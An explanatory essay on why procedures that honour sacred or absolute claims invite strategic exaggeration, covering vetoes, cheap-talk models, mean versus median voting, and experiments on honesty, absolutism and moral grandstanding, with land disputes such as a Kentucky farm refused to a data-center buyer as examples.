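# Strategic Exaggeration of Sacred Values When Vetoes or Strong Preferences Are Rewarded

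## What an absolute claim is and why honouring it creates a problem

In a group decision, one person may hold a value that they believe no payment or public benefit could justify giving up. Psychologists call such values sacred or protected. Some procedures give them special weight, for instance by letting a single objector stop a project. These procedures also give people with ordinary objections a reason to engage in strategic exaggeration, which means presenting those objections as sacred to gain the extra weight. The problem occurs in environmental disputes, negotiations over territory and lawsuits about religious freedom.

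Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, recently declared their farmland outside Maysville, Kentucky, not for sale. According to *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026), an unnamed AI company wanted land there for a data center and offered Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres and Bare $48,000 an acre for 463. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre. "I don't want your money, I don't need your money," Huddleston told a local broadcaster. The women could keep their own land out of the project, but the use of neighbouring land was a matter for the whole county. The company bought from willing neighbours, officials spoke of hundreds of permanent jobs, and the planning commission approved the rezoning of more than 2,000 acres.

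A sacred value is one its holder refuses to trade against other goods, whatever the gain. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and so rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Such values need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and the autonomy of the individual. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) instead defines protected values by an individual's resistance to trade-offs, particularly economic ones. The difference matters when someone objects alone. A man who refuses to trade away a grove that his neighbours find unremarkable can hold a protected value that is not sacred under Tetlock and colleagues' definition.

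An absolute claim is a statement that a value may not be traded off, whatever is offered in return, whether or not the speaker means it. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declarations about its sacred values are expressed preferences, which its members' choices may contradict.

### What refusing every trade-off means

People will trade most goods at some rate. Let *g* stand for the amount of grove and *m* for the amount of everything else, measured in money. Someone with an ordinary preference might value the pair at 50*g* + *m*, so 50 units of money would exactly make up for losing one unit of grove. Economists call the 50 a marginal rate of substitution, and Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe a protected value as one for which this rate is infinite. The holder prefers (*g*, *m*) to (*g* − 1, *m′*) however large *m′* is.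 Economists call this a lexicographic preference because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the groves first and the money only if the groves tie. Its holder may still care about money, and will choose the cheaper of two routes that both spare the grove.

Lexicographic (dictionary-order) preferences only approximately describe the psychology of protected values. Baron and Spranca argue that these values express rules about actions rather than about consequences. Baron and Leshner report that people who hold a protected value about forests tend to call destroying a small forest just as bad as destroying a large one, and are less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of several. Someone with a strictly lexicographic preference for more grove would accept a narrow road over a wide one and would fell one grove to save three, while someone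 with a rule against felling might refuse to do either. A chair who hopes to find a compromise needs to know whether a person holds such a preference or such a rule.

Infinite values also prevent people's interests from being added together in a useful way. Baron and Leshner imagine a survey that asks how much extra tax people would pay to save a forest. If one respondent puts the forest's value at infinity, the average is infinite whatever everyone else answers, so that person dominates the decision. If another respondent makes an absolute claim on the opposite side, say for the lives that the money could save instead, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so no decision can be reached.

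An absolute claim is different from an intense preference, though the two are easy to confuse. Preference intensity is how much an outcome matters to a person, not which outcome they prefer. Two residents may both want the library open on Sundays, but one wants it more because Sunday is her only free day to study, while the other would just find it convenient. Even a very intense preference can have a price. A widow may grieve over leaving her house and still sell it for three times its value. Lim and Baron examined protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found that these values did not appear to result from simple strength of feeling or from posturing, though people answering a researcher's questions presumably have less to gain by posturing than people bargaining over a road.

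### Why a procedure might honour the claim

Ordinary vote counting doesn't measure how strongly people care. Suppose three people gain 1 unit each from a proposal and two lose 10 each. The proposal passes by three votes to two, and the group is 17 units worse off. One remedy is a veto, which lets a single participant stop a decision. For example, if a housing cooperative can sell its shared garden only by unanimous consent, each member has a veto. But a veto given to everyone also lets mildly annoyed members block a decision, so it is tempting to reserve it for those who say that something sacred is at stake.

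Sacred values also deserve separate treatment because the majority may be unable to compensate the loser afterwards. A town that takes someone's parking space can pay for it, but when the value is sacred, the payment may itself do harm. Tetlock and colleagues argue that even weighing such a value damages it ("To compare is to destroy"), because putting a price on a friendship or a child disqualifies a person from being a proper friend or parent.

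Some experiments suggest that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value can make them angrier and more opposed to a deal. In Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, the psychologist Adam Waytz describes interviews that Jeremy Ginges and colleagues held in 2007 with Israelis and Palestinians who found compromise on issues such as the West Bank wholly unacceptable. They expressed more outrage and more support for violence when the proposed deal included money, but their opposition fell when the other side offered to give up something sacred of its own. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about a possible disarmament deal. Among those who treated the country's nuclear programme as sacred, adding $40 billion to the deal lowered support and raised anger. The deals in these studies were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence of how people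 feel about an offer than of what they would do if offered real money. Still, a committee that overrides a sacred value and expects a payment to settle the matter is likely to make things worse.

Sometimes the loss is also permanent. In September 2026 a US appeals court declined to rehear three lawsuits over Oak Flat, an Arizona site sacred to the Western Apache where a company plans a copper mine. Judge Susan Graber, in a dissent joined by ten other judges, wrote of an "irreversible desecration of a place, of a religion, and of a people" (Rickert, 2026, *Eleven Ninth Circuit Judges Urge Supreme Court to Protect Oak Flat*).

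American law has nonetheless refused to turn such claims into vetoes. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988). The Forest Service wanted to build the last six miles of a 75-mile road in northwestern California through Chimney Rock, high country that Yurok, Karok and Tolowa people use for rituals requiring privacy and silence. A study commissioned by the Service concluded that any available route would do "serious and irreparable damage" to the sacred areas, and nobody disputed that the beliefs were sincere. The Court held, five to three, that the Constitution's guarantee of religious freedom did not forbid the road. The majority was willing to assume that the road would virtually destroy the tribes' ability to practise their religion, but wrote that the guarantee could give no citizen "a veto over public programs" that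 do not prohibit religious exercise. It reasoned that government could not operate if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs, since some people sincerely find foreign aid or conservation projects essential to their spiritual well-being and others find the same projects deeply offensive. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the ruling left Native Americans with no constitutional protection against perhaps the gravest threat to their religious practices.

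The majority worries about the number of honest claims, which would be a problem even if nobody lied. Once making a claim brings a benefit, people will also make dishonest ones.

### The incentive to claim falsely

Suppose the Kentucky planning commission had promised to leave alone any land that a neighbour declared beyond price. Huddleston gave up more than $4 million by refusing to sell her own fields. Declaring the fields next door sacred would have taken her only an evening at a public hearing, and a neighbour who merely disliked the noise could have done the same. Economists call a statement like that cheap talk, meaning that making it requires little or no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A buyer's "this is my final offer" is an everyday example.

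A costly signal is an act that shows what someone is like because people who are different would not benefit from doing it. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Pennsylvania. Mervin Raudabaugh rejected $60,000 an acre for 261 acres and instead sold the development rights to a farmland trust for just under $2 million, a sale that guarantees the land will stay in farming. He still owns the land, so he gave up less than the difference between the two sums, but an owner holding out for a better price would not have sold those rights. A committee member who only speaks against a road has given the others no comparable evidence.

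Baron and Leshner mention in passing, without counting cases, that negotiators often falsely claim protected values as a ploy. Such ploys block projects, and they also teach listeners to expect exaggeration. Those listeners then discount every absolute claim, including the true ones, so a person with a real sacred value gets less protection than the procedure promised.

Not every claim that later gives way is a ploy, however. In Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, the researchers set out three things that a negotiator may be doing in calling an issue sacred: stating a real constraint, using a tactic to get more, or expressing something "pseudo-sacred", which is sacred under some conditions and not under others. These correspond to three kinds of claim:

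- A **sincere claim** is one the speaker would keep at any cost. A man says he will never sell the family house, and he still refuses when he can no longer pay his debts.
- A **conditional claim** is one the speaker means but drops when keeping it becomes expensive. The man turns down every offer for years, then sells to pay for his wife's medical care.
- A **tactical claim** is one the speaker makes for what it wins. The man has a figure in mind and hopes the buyer will reach it.

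The man with the conditional claim is not lying when he makes it, and he may not know his own limit. This makes him hard to handle with any procedure that relies on catching liars. He may also be common, since in a classroom negotiation that Tenbrunsel and colleagues ran, a focus on sacred issues led to more deadlock only when both sides believed they had a good alternative to a deal.

One person can also move between the three. Bare, the daughter in Kentucky, signed a contract to sell, partly because she feared the company would invoke eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale. She and her mother then pulled out, and she later turned down more than $22 million. For a short time she acted as someone with a conditional claim would, but nothing in this suggests pretence. Values can also harden over longer periods. The Iranian nuclear programme had no long religious history, yet Dehghani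 and colleagues found people who would not give it up however great the cost. A tactical claim might well harden in the same way in someone who has repeated it for years. The labels therefore describe a claim at a particular time better than they describe a person.

### A road through a grove

Suppose a committee of five votes on whether to build a road through a grove. Four members would each gain 10 units from the road, on some common measure of benefit, and the fifth objects. In one case in ten, the objector holds a sacred value that the committee wants to respect. In the other nine, the objector would only lose 5 units, from the noise and the lost shade. The other members can't tell which case they are in.

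| | Sacred value | Ordinary objection |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1 case in 10 | 9 cases in 10 |
| Gain to the other four | 40 | 40 |
| Loss to the objector | no number of units makes up for it | 5 |
| What the committee would do if it knew | leave the grove alone | build, for a net gain of 35 |

The nine ordinary cases can include both tactical and conditional claims, and the arithmetic is the same for both. Some objectors would know that their loss is 5, while others would believe that the grove was beyond price until they had to give something up to keep holding out.

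If objectors always told the truth, the committee could leave the grove alone whenever it heard an absolute claim and build whenever it did not. Over ten such votes it would, on average, build nine roads worth 35 each, or 315 units in all, and spare the one sacred grove. But an objector who stands to lose 5 can avoid the loss by making an absolute claim, without penalty, while the other four forgo 40. If every objector reasons this way, the committee builds nothing and forgoes the 315 units. It also learns nothing from the claims, because the chance that an objector is sincere is still one in ten after making one. Economists call this pooling, meaning that sincere and tactical objectors behave alike. In the opposite case, called separating, they behave differently, so the claim is informative.

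If the committee cannot tell sincere absolute claims from exaggerated ones, it could ignore them all and build every time. Building ten roads would bring nine gains of 35 and one of 40, or 355 units, but would override one sacred value. Giving way to every claim is the better policy only if the committee regards that one override as worse than losing 355 units. It cannot avoid this comparison by giving the sacred value infinite weight, as a sincere objector does, because then even a one-in-a-million chance that an objector was sincere would stop a road.

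## How much exaggeration each decision rule invites

A group can check whether a decision rule rewards overstatement before adopting it. The group writes down what one participant really wants, holds everyone else's statements fixed, and works out what it would decide if that participant told the truth. It then checks whether a false statement would lead to a decision the participant likes better. The improvement is the reward for misreporting. If no participant could gain this way, whatever they want and whatever the others say, the rule is strategyproof.

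### A veto for anyone who claims one

If an absolute claim is enough to stop the road through the grove, exaggerating spares an ordinary objector a loss of 5 units. Nothing the other four members say can change that, so the objector doesn't need skill or inside knowledge. Even someone who would lose only a tenth of a unit has the same reason to make the claim.

The committee can infer less from a claim as *q*, the share of ordinary objectors who make it, rises. One objector in ten is sincere and always makes the claim, so the chance that a claimant is sincere is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*). That chance is 100% if no ordinary objector exaggerates, about 18% if half do, and 10% if all do (pooling). Under pooling, the committee loses an average of 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 units per decision compared with a committee that could see who was sincere. Sincere objectors keep their grove only as long as the other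 members tolerate that loss.

The committee might hope to do better by asking for degrees. It could have objectors rate their objection from 0 to 10 and stop the road only at 9 or above, but then it would receive a great many 9s and 10s. Everyone who would rather not have the road wants the same decision, however mildly or absolutely they want it, so they will all choose whichever statement is likeliest to bring it about. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general result. It concerns equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If a speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is, then in equilibrium the speaker must be indifferent among all the statements that speakers actually make. With only two possible outcomes, no such statement can stop the road more often than another. A strategyproof rule for choosing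 between two outcomes therefore can't take account of intensity at all, as long as statements are free. (Charging for claims or rationing them changes this, because an objector with little to lose may then prefer to stay quiet.)

### Averages and medians

Many group decisions are about an amount, so members can compromise on a number in between. Suppose five members must decide what percentage of a forest to protect, and they want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90. If they all report honestly and the group takes the mean, it protects 46%. If the others stay honest, the member who wants 50% can get exactly that by reporting 70%, or the member who wants 20% can pull the mean down to 42% by reporting 0%.

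A chair might try to discourage exaggeration by discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores. This stops the member who wants 20, because the chair discards that member's report whether it is 20 or 0, but the member who wants 50 only has to exaggerate more.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Best report for the member who wants 50 | Result then |
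|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46 | 70 | 50 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest reports | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Median | 40 | 50, or anything else above 40 | 40 |

The median is the middle report, with as many reports above it as below. The member who wants 50 would like to raise it, but any report above 40 leaves it at 40, and a report below 40 can only lower it. Similarly, the member who wants 20 can only leave the median at 40 or raise it. This makes the median strategyproof, provided that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite amount and likes results less the further they fall from it on either side. The preferences of a member who thinks that felling any of the forest is as bad as felling all of it aren't quite single-peaked, but that member's best report is still an honest 100.

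The drawback of this protection is that the median ignores how far each member is from the middle. If the member who wants 90 had wanted 41, the committee would still protect 40%. A majority vote on the grove works the same way, because it takes the median of five yes-or-no reports, and the committee builds the road every time. A committee that adopts either rule chooses to give sacred values no extra weight.

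The mean gives extra weight to outlying views only while people report them honestly. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes the statistician Francis Galton, who complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". The paper also shows that when members are strategic, everyone who wants more than the final result reports the maximum, everyone who wants less reports the minimum, and at most one person reports something in between. In the forest example, the members who want 20, 30 and 40 all report 0, those who want 50 and 90 report 100, and the mean is 40. That is a reasonable result, but the chair can't tell which of the two members who reported 100 cares more about the forest.

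Louis and his co-authors compared three voting rules in a laboratory with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different ideal number, known to the whole group, and earned less the further the group's choice fell from it. Some sessions used the mean of the votes, some the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest votes, and some the median. On average, votes lay 20.3 points from the voter's true ideal under the mean, 19.5 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant. In the published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the researchers conclude that voters keep polarizing unless the organizer discards nearly all the extreme votes.

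Many students misreported even under the median. Those whose ideal was in the middle voted within 2.8 points of it on average, while those at the edges voted 18.6 points away from theirs, about as far as under the mean. The students at the edges had little reason to be accurate because their votes rarely changed the outcome. The group's choice was still within 2.3 points of what honest voting would have produced, compared with 8.5 points away under the mean. Because people may misreport under a strategyproof rule even when they gain nothing by it, a chair who uses one should not treat the individual ballots as a record of what members value.

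*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a similar result for a more complicated decision. In the experiment, 120 participants, again in groups of five, divided a budget of 100 among three public projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the other half used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added to 100. Only 6% of votes were sincere under the mean, against 19% under the scaled median. Participants learned quickly. When they didn't know what the others wanted, the share of sincere votes under the mean fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. The scaling makes the median rule slightly open to manipulation, but none of the participants who could have exploited this worked out how. Payoffs averaged 39.3 a round under the scaled median and 33.3 under the mean.

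In these experiments, the ends of the scale limited how far anyone could exaggerate. When researchers ask people what a forest is worth in money, the answers have no upper limit. Averaging them can produce the infinite and undefined totals that Baron and Leshner warn of, whether respondents are tactical or sincere. The median avoids both problems. If five households value a forest at $10, $20, $30, $40 and infinity, the median is $30, and it would still be $30 if the fifth household had said $50. Baron and Leshner also mention asking people only whether they would accept a stated sum. Each respondent then gives a single yes or no, but someone who hopes to influence policy can still refuse whatever sum is offered.

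### More than two options

The median rule requires options that lie along a line. Committees often face options that don't, such as a road through the grove, a tunnel under it or a bus service instead. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in Kube and Puppe's *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (2008), then applies. If there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof voting rule is dictatorship, under which one person's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting on the road, because there are only two alternatives, or to the median, because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings.

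Kube and Puppe's experiment illustrates the theorem in practice. Committees of three chose among alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with each member giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference. The first member's true order was *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the second's *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, and the third's *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. If all three are honest, *b* wins with 10 points and *a* comes second with 9. But the first member can pretend that *b* is the worst, giving it 1 point, and give 3 to *d*, which has no chance of winning. Then *b* falls to 8 and *a* wins with 9. The first member has presented an acceptable second choice as intolerable, much as a tactical claimant presents an inconvenient road as a desecration.

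The theorem guarantees only that someone, in some situation, could gain by misreporting. Rules still differ a great deal in how large those gains are and how easily people can find them. Under a free veto, it is obvious which lie would help, but in the points vote the first member has to predict fairly well how the others will vote, and may end up with *c* if the prediction is wrong.

The number of voters also matters. Suppose a city asks its residents to grade several plans from 0 to 10 and adopts the plan with the highest total. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014), an earlier version of which appeared as *Overstating* (2010), shows that strategic voters in a large election would use only the two ends of such a scale. One resident's grades matter only if two plans are nearly tied. Among many thousands of voters, the chance of tipping a near-tie grows in proportion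 to the gap between the resident's grades for the two plans, so a 10-point gap is ten times as likely to tip it as a 1-point gap. The city would therefore get the same result by asking residents to approve or reject each plan. By the same reasoning, if a consultation let people mark a plan as violating something sacred, everyone who wanted the plan to fail would mark it that way.

This result does not hold for small electorates. In a committee of five, for example, the last member to grade the options might most want no road, accept a tunnel and hate the surface road. The other four members' grades total either 20 for no road, 25 for the tunnel and 10 for the surface road, or 5, 22 and 25 respectively, and the last member doesn't know which. The member gives 10 to no road and 0 to the surface road. Giving the tunnel 10 would defeat the member's favourite in the first case, and giving it 0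 would let the surface road win in the second. With a 4, no road wins in the first case and the tunnel wins in the second, which is the best the member can get in each. So strategic voters on small committees can give moderate grades. But the 4 comes from a guess about the other members' grades, and would be the same whether the member liked the tunnel a lot or only a little.

### When interests partly agree

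The speakers discussed so far want to win and have no reason to want the group well informed. Often, though, people want to some degree both to win and to inform the group. A resident may want the council to understand how a road will affect her so that it provides a sensible amount of screening, but she may also want somewhat more screening than the council thinks fair. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much cheap talk can convey in such a case. In equilibrium, the informed person reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

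Suppose the resident's harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the council knew the harm, it would plant one metre of hedge per unit, but the resident wants 10 metres more than that. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would add 10 if the council believed her and 20 if it subtracted 10. But she can credibly say "slight" or "serious", with the line between them at 30. If she says "slight", the council plants 15 metres, to match the average harm in that range, and if she says "serious", it plants 65. A resident whose harm is 20 wants 30 metres, so she will admit that her harm is slight, because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. At a harm of exactly 30 she wants 40 metres, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so she is indifferent between the two answers.

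She could credibly use five categories if she wanted only 2 extra metres, but nothing she said would be informative if she wanted 25 or more. Each category is also wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, according to lecture notes from Columbia University. With a gap of 2 metres, the lowest category runs from 0 to 4 and the highest from 64 to 100, so someone whose harm is 100 has to use the same word as someone whose harm is 65. Cheap talk can separate small objections from middling ones fairly well, but it is least precise about the largest losses, where a chair trying to recognise a sacred value most needs detail.

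### Why people often tell the truth anyway

In several experiments, committee members were more honest than these models predict. Le Quement and Marcin (2017), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, recruited 384 students in Bonn. Committees of three had to guess whether a hidden jar was red or blue. In the main version, each member privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, and the ball matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The members then announced a colour to each other and voted. Some earned 160 points for correctly choosing red but only 40 for correctly choosing blue, others had the reverse, and everyone knew which members had which payoffs. In theory, announcements between people with such different stakes should have been uninformative. Yet 82% of participants consistently reported what they had seen, and only 18% consistently lied when the ball went against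 their interest.

Dislike of lying explains only part of this. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) ran a similar game in which members also earned a bonus for voting red, whatever the truth was. Members again sent more truthful messages than their expected earnings justified. Breitmoser and Valasek attribute this mainly to overreaction, meaning that members read too much into the evidence and greatly overestimated how often their own vote would decide the outcome. Members told the truth largely because they believed the committee needed their information to get the right answer.

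Committee members judging the colour of a jar all earn more when the committee gets it right. A person deciding whether to call a grove sacred is in a different position, because their feelings about the grove are not evidence about a question that everyone wants answered correctly. An objector who overestimates how much their statement matters also has more reason to make it strong. The budget experiment is a closer comparison because people reported their own preferences, and when the mean of the reports set the outcome, sincere reporting almost disappeared within five rounds. Honesty also doesn't restrain people with conditional claims, because they believe what they are saying.

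Members may also exaggerate less when they know less about each other's preferences. In Kube and Puppe's points vote, about 75% of members who knew only their own preferences ranked the options sincerely, compared with only 31% of those who knew the others' preferences. Among members who had also seen the actual votes and could gain from a false ranking, about half gave one. A chair can therefore expect more honesty when members vote at the same time, without declaring their positions first. Honesty is also more likely when the question is one of fact, when members will not face the same kind of decision repeatedly, and when a profitable lie is hard to work out. A free veto offers little of this protection, because an objector can see what an absolute claim will achieve without knowing anything about the other members.

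In the grove committee, a free veto could do much more harm once members learn to exaggerate. If 18% of ordinary objectors made false claims, the same share as Le Quement and Marcin's consistent liars, a claimant would be sincere 38% of the time and the loss from the free veto would be 5.7 units per decision. If 98% made them, matching the share of insincere votes in Puppe and Rollmann's fifth round, the chance of sincerity would fall back to 10% and the loss would rise to about 31 units. A committee that tried a free veto for one or two decisions might see only the smaller loss.

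## How reputation and status reward absolute positions

Suppose the committee in the grove example replaces the free veto with a majority vote. An objector who would lose 5 units if the road were built could then no longer block it by exaggerating that loss into a claim that the grove is beyond price. But neighbours watching the meeting may still admire a member who makes this claim. If their admiration is worth 2 units to the objector, exaggerating still brings a gain, whether or not the committee builds the road.

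The admiration could tempt even members who want the road to call the grove sacred. Under the free veto, a member who gains 10 units from the road would never do this, because it would mean giving up 10 to gain 2. Under majority vote, one of the four supporters can make the claim and vote against the road, which still passes by three votes to two, leaving that member with 12. If two supporters try this, the road fails and each of them has 2 instead of 10. Abolishing the veto therefore makes false claims less harmful, but also safer for people who previously had no reason to make them.

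This matters only if people admire absolutism. Most of the relevant experiments study absolute statements about lying, a convenient test because nearly everyone lies sometimes.

### The cost of admitting exceptions

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, ran six studies with 3,545 participants. In the first, 1,021 people read a television interview with an invented candidate from their own party, who said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it is sometimes okay. The participants then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to vote for him averaged 3.01 if he had said lying was never okay and 2.36 if he had said it was sometimes okay. They rated the candidate who had rejected all lying as more hypocritical but also more moral.

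The second study added a candidate whom the interviewer never asked about honesty, and 564 participants rated the candidates before and after learning of the lie.

| What the candidate said about lying | Willingness to vote for him before the lie came out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |
| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 |

The candidate who had ruled out lying lost the most support, a penalty for hypocrisy. Earlier research by Jillian Jordan and colleagues had similarly found that people think worse of someone who condemns illegal downloading and then does it than of someone who does it without having condemned it. But the candidate who admitted exceptions had started so far behind that the absolute candidate still had more support after the penalty. The silent candidate did about as well as the absolute one throughout, so the gap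 came almost entirely from the harm of admitting exceptions. A procedure that makes every member say whether a value is absolute therefore forces people with ordinary objections to choose between exaggerating and making a damaging admission, when many of them would have preferred to say nothing.

These were opinions about an imaginary politician, so Huppert and colleagues also ran two experiments with money at stake. Participants learned what a partner had said about lying, and whether that partner had lied about a coin flip in an earlier game. The partner, who had a financial reason to lie, then sent them a message that they could either rely on or pay to check.

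| Partner's stated view of lying | Relied on the message, first experiment | Relied on the message, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never okay | 46% | 47% |
| Rarely okay | 45% | 42% |
| Sometimes okay | 29% | 31% |

Each percentage combines partners who had lied with partners who had told the truth. In the first experiment, the lies left the liar slightly worse off and helped someone else, and participants gave more weight to what partners said about lying than to whether they had lied. In the second, the lies were selfish, and behaviour mattered much more. 60% relied on partners who had told the truth and 20% on those who had lied. After a selfish lie, participants no longer rated the absolutist as significantly more moral than the partner who admitted exceptions, but they didn't rate the absolutist as worse.

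Fewer than one in five participants in these two experiments thought that lying is never okay, so agreement alone doesn't explain why they favored the absolutist. In the first experiment, even those who thought lying was sometimes acceptable tended to rate the absolutist as more moral than someone who shared their view. Huppert and colleagues suggest that listeners treat the statement as a forecast. A person who says "never" may still lie, but listeners expect fewer lies from that person than from someone who has announced exceptions.

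Speakers seem to know this. When the researchers asked 154 people in a university laboratory for their own view, 10% said that lying is never okay. When they asked the same people which view they would state to win the public's trust, 29% chose "never". So at most about a third of those who chose "never" to win trust held that view themselves.

The researchers also surveyed 166 local government officials in the United States. The officials expected that if a news report exposed them in a lie, voters would trust them more if they had previously ruled out lying than if they had admitted exceptions. Only 36% said that they never lie, but 52% chose "never" as their private view and 58% as their public one. The difference between the private and public answers could easily be due to chance. Perhaps officials are more sincere absolutists than students, or perhaps they treat any survey as public.

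It isn't clear how well this carries over to a grove. Huppert and colleagues point out that people may forgive a broken promise never to lie because they think some lying is unavoidable. Never selling a piece of land is much easier, so a claimant who later takes the money could lose more standing than the lying candidate did. But admitting that the grove has a price might also hurt someone's standing more than admitting to white lies, if Tetlock and colleagues are right that people see merely weighing a sacred value as a betrayal. The penalty for hypocrisy may also depend on the country, since American participants in a supplementary study punished it more heavily than Indian participants did.

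### Refusing to look at the figures

A member can also show absolutism by declining to find out what a compromise would bring. Suppose the chair circulates an estimate of the road's benefits and one member says, "I don't need to read it." A purely practical listener should think less of that member, since the estimate is already at hand and might matter. Jensen, Levine and colleagues found the opposite reaction when the value at stake was honesty, in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*.

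In one study, 199 people considered an employee who is about to give a presentation in an ill-fitting suit and wants a colleague's opinion. Among those who judged the case both with and without a spare suit available, 44% favored telling the truth in one version and lying in the other, so the spare suit was relevant to them, at least. Yet when participants didn't know whether there was a spare suit, only 29% said the colleague should find out before answering, and 58% said the colleague should just tell the truth.

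In a later experiment, a player had to report the result of a coin flip, and the report would win or lose money for someone else. The truth was as likely to hurt that person as to help. Participants thought better of players who reported truthfully without checking the effect than of players who checked first. They also put more trust in the players who hadn't checked. When guessing the value of a jar of coins, participants moved their guesses 68% of the way towards the advice of a player who hadn't checked, compared with 52% for one who had.

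Jensen and colleagues attribute this to fear of harmful lies. Someone who checks the consequences might be planning either a kind lie or a cruel one. In one of their experiments, observers estimated that a player who had checked had about a 25% chance of telling a harmful lie. When real players played the game, only one of the 78 who checked and learned that the truth would help the other person lied, so the observers were rewarding a precaution against something that rarely happened.

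The preference for players who told the truth without looking at the amounts disappeared when players who looked could rule out the harmful lie in advance. In an experiment with 770 participants, some players committed, before looking, to whichever report would help the other person. Their moral ratings averaged 5.34 out of 7, the same as those of players who told the truth without looking. Without such a commitment, the averages were 4.69 for players who looked and 5.41 for those who did not. This suggests that a committee member can be flexible without losing respect by naming the feared outcome and ruling it out. For example, a member could say "I would accept a road, but never one that fells the old oaks" instead of "I'd have to see the numbers," which leaves the grove's defenders unsure whether the oaks will be cut down.

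That advice goes beyond the data. In supplementary studies, Jensen and colleagues found no similar reward for helping others unconditionally, so people may admire unconditional honesty more than unconditional commitment to other values.

### Agreement changes the reward

So far the listeners have had no particular stake in the speaker's view, but at a hearing about a road, many will have already taken sides. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, studied how listeners judge moral objectivists and relativists. In these experiments, an objectivist says that when two people disagree about a moral issue, at most one can be correct, while a relativist says that each can be correct by their own standards. An opponent can infer from objectivism, as from an absolute claim, that the speaker sees little room for accommodation. The two are still different, since an objectivist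 could believe that there is one correct price for the grove.

When participants didn't know which moral issue was at stake, they preferred relativists to objectivists. They rated relativists as more tolerant and empathic, as having better character, and as better neighbours or friends. In one of the two studies, participants rated objectivists as more serious about morality, but this didn't make participants like them more.

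In the third study, 440 participants were told whether each person they were judging shared their view on a specific issue, drawn from a list of 44. Participants who disagreed with the person still rated relativists as having better moral character, but those who agreed rated objectivists higher. The objectivists' advantage grew with the strength of the participant's opinion, although it came mainly from participants who were themselves objectivists about the issue. An uncompromising speaker is therefore likely to be rewarded most by people who share the speaker's view of the grove and care intensely about it.

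In the fourth study, Moss and colleagues asked 352 people to answer in ways that would "look good" to someone who agreed with them about an issue and to someone who disagreed, in either order. Participants chose the objectivist answer more often for the ally. When the listener was an opponent, 67% thought it more important to seem tolerant than committed, compared with 21% when the listener was an ally.

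But people may know how to please an audience without habitually doing it. The fifth study divided 1,094 participants into three groups. Two groups were told that a future participant would see and evaluate their answers. In one group this evaluator agreed with them, and in the other the evaluator disagreed. The third group heard nothing about an evaluator. The rates of objectivist and relativist answers were about the same across the three groups. Moss and colleagues suspect that an anonymous stranger on the internet was too weak an audience, or that participants avoided changing their answers because it would look like vanity. They also concede that reputation may have less influence on such judgments than their theory says. The fourth study can't show whether people adjust their answers unprompted, because it asked them to make a good impression. None of these studies tested a much stronger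 audience, such as neighbours whom a committee member will meet for the next twenty years.

### Outdoing the last speaker

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call the use of moral talk for self-promotion "moral grandstanding," a term they examined in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016) and later in a book. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, grandstanders want others to think them morally impressive, or at least decent, and say something moral to satisfy that wish. They need not be lying, so a woman who truly believes the grove is sacred is still grandstanding if she announces it to win applause.

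Two of the forms of moral grandstanding that Tosi and Warmke describe apply closely to absolute claims. One is "trumping up", or turning something that was not a moral issue into one, as when an objector who dislikes traffic noise calls the road a desecration. The other is "ramping up", in which speakers make stronger and stronger claims to seem more morally sensitive than their peers. At a hearing, the first resident might call the road a pity. The second might say the town would be ashamed of it for generations, and the third that no decent person could name a price for the grove. A fourth resident who had planned to ask for a narrower road would then look callous. The escalation naturally stops at an absolute claim, because nobody can make a stronger one.

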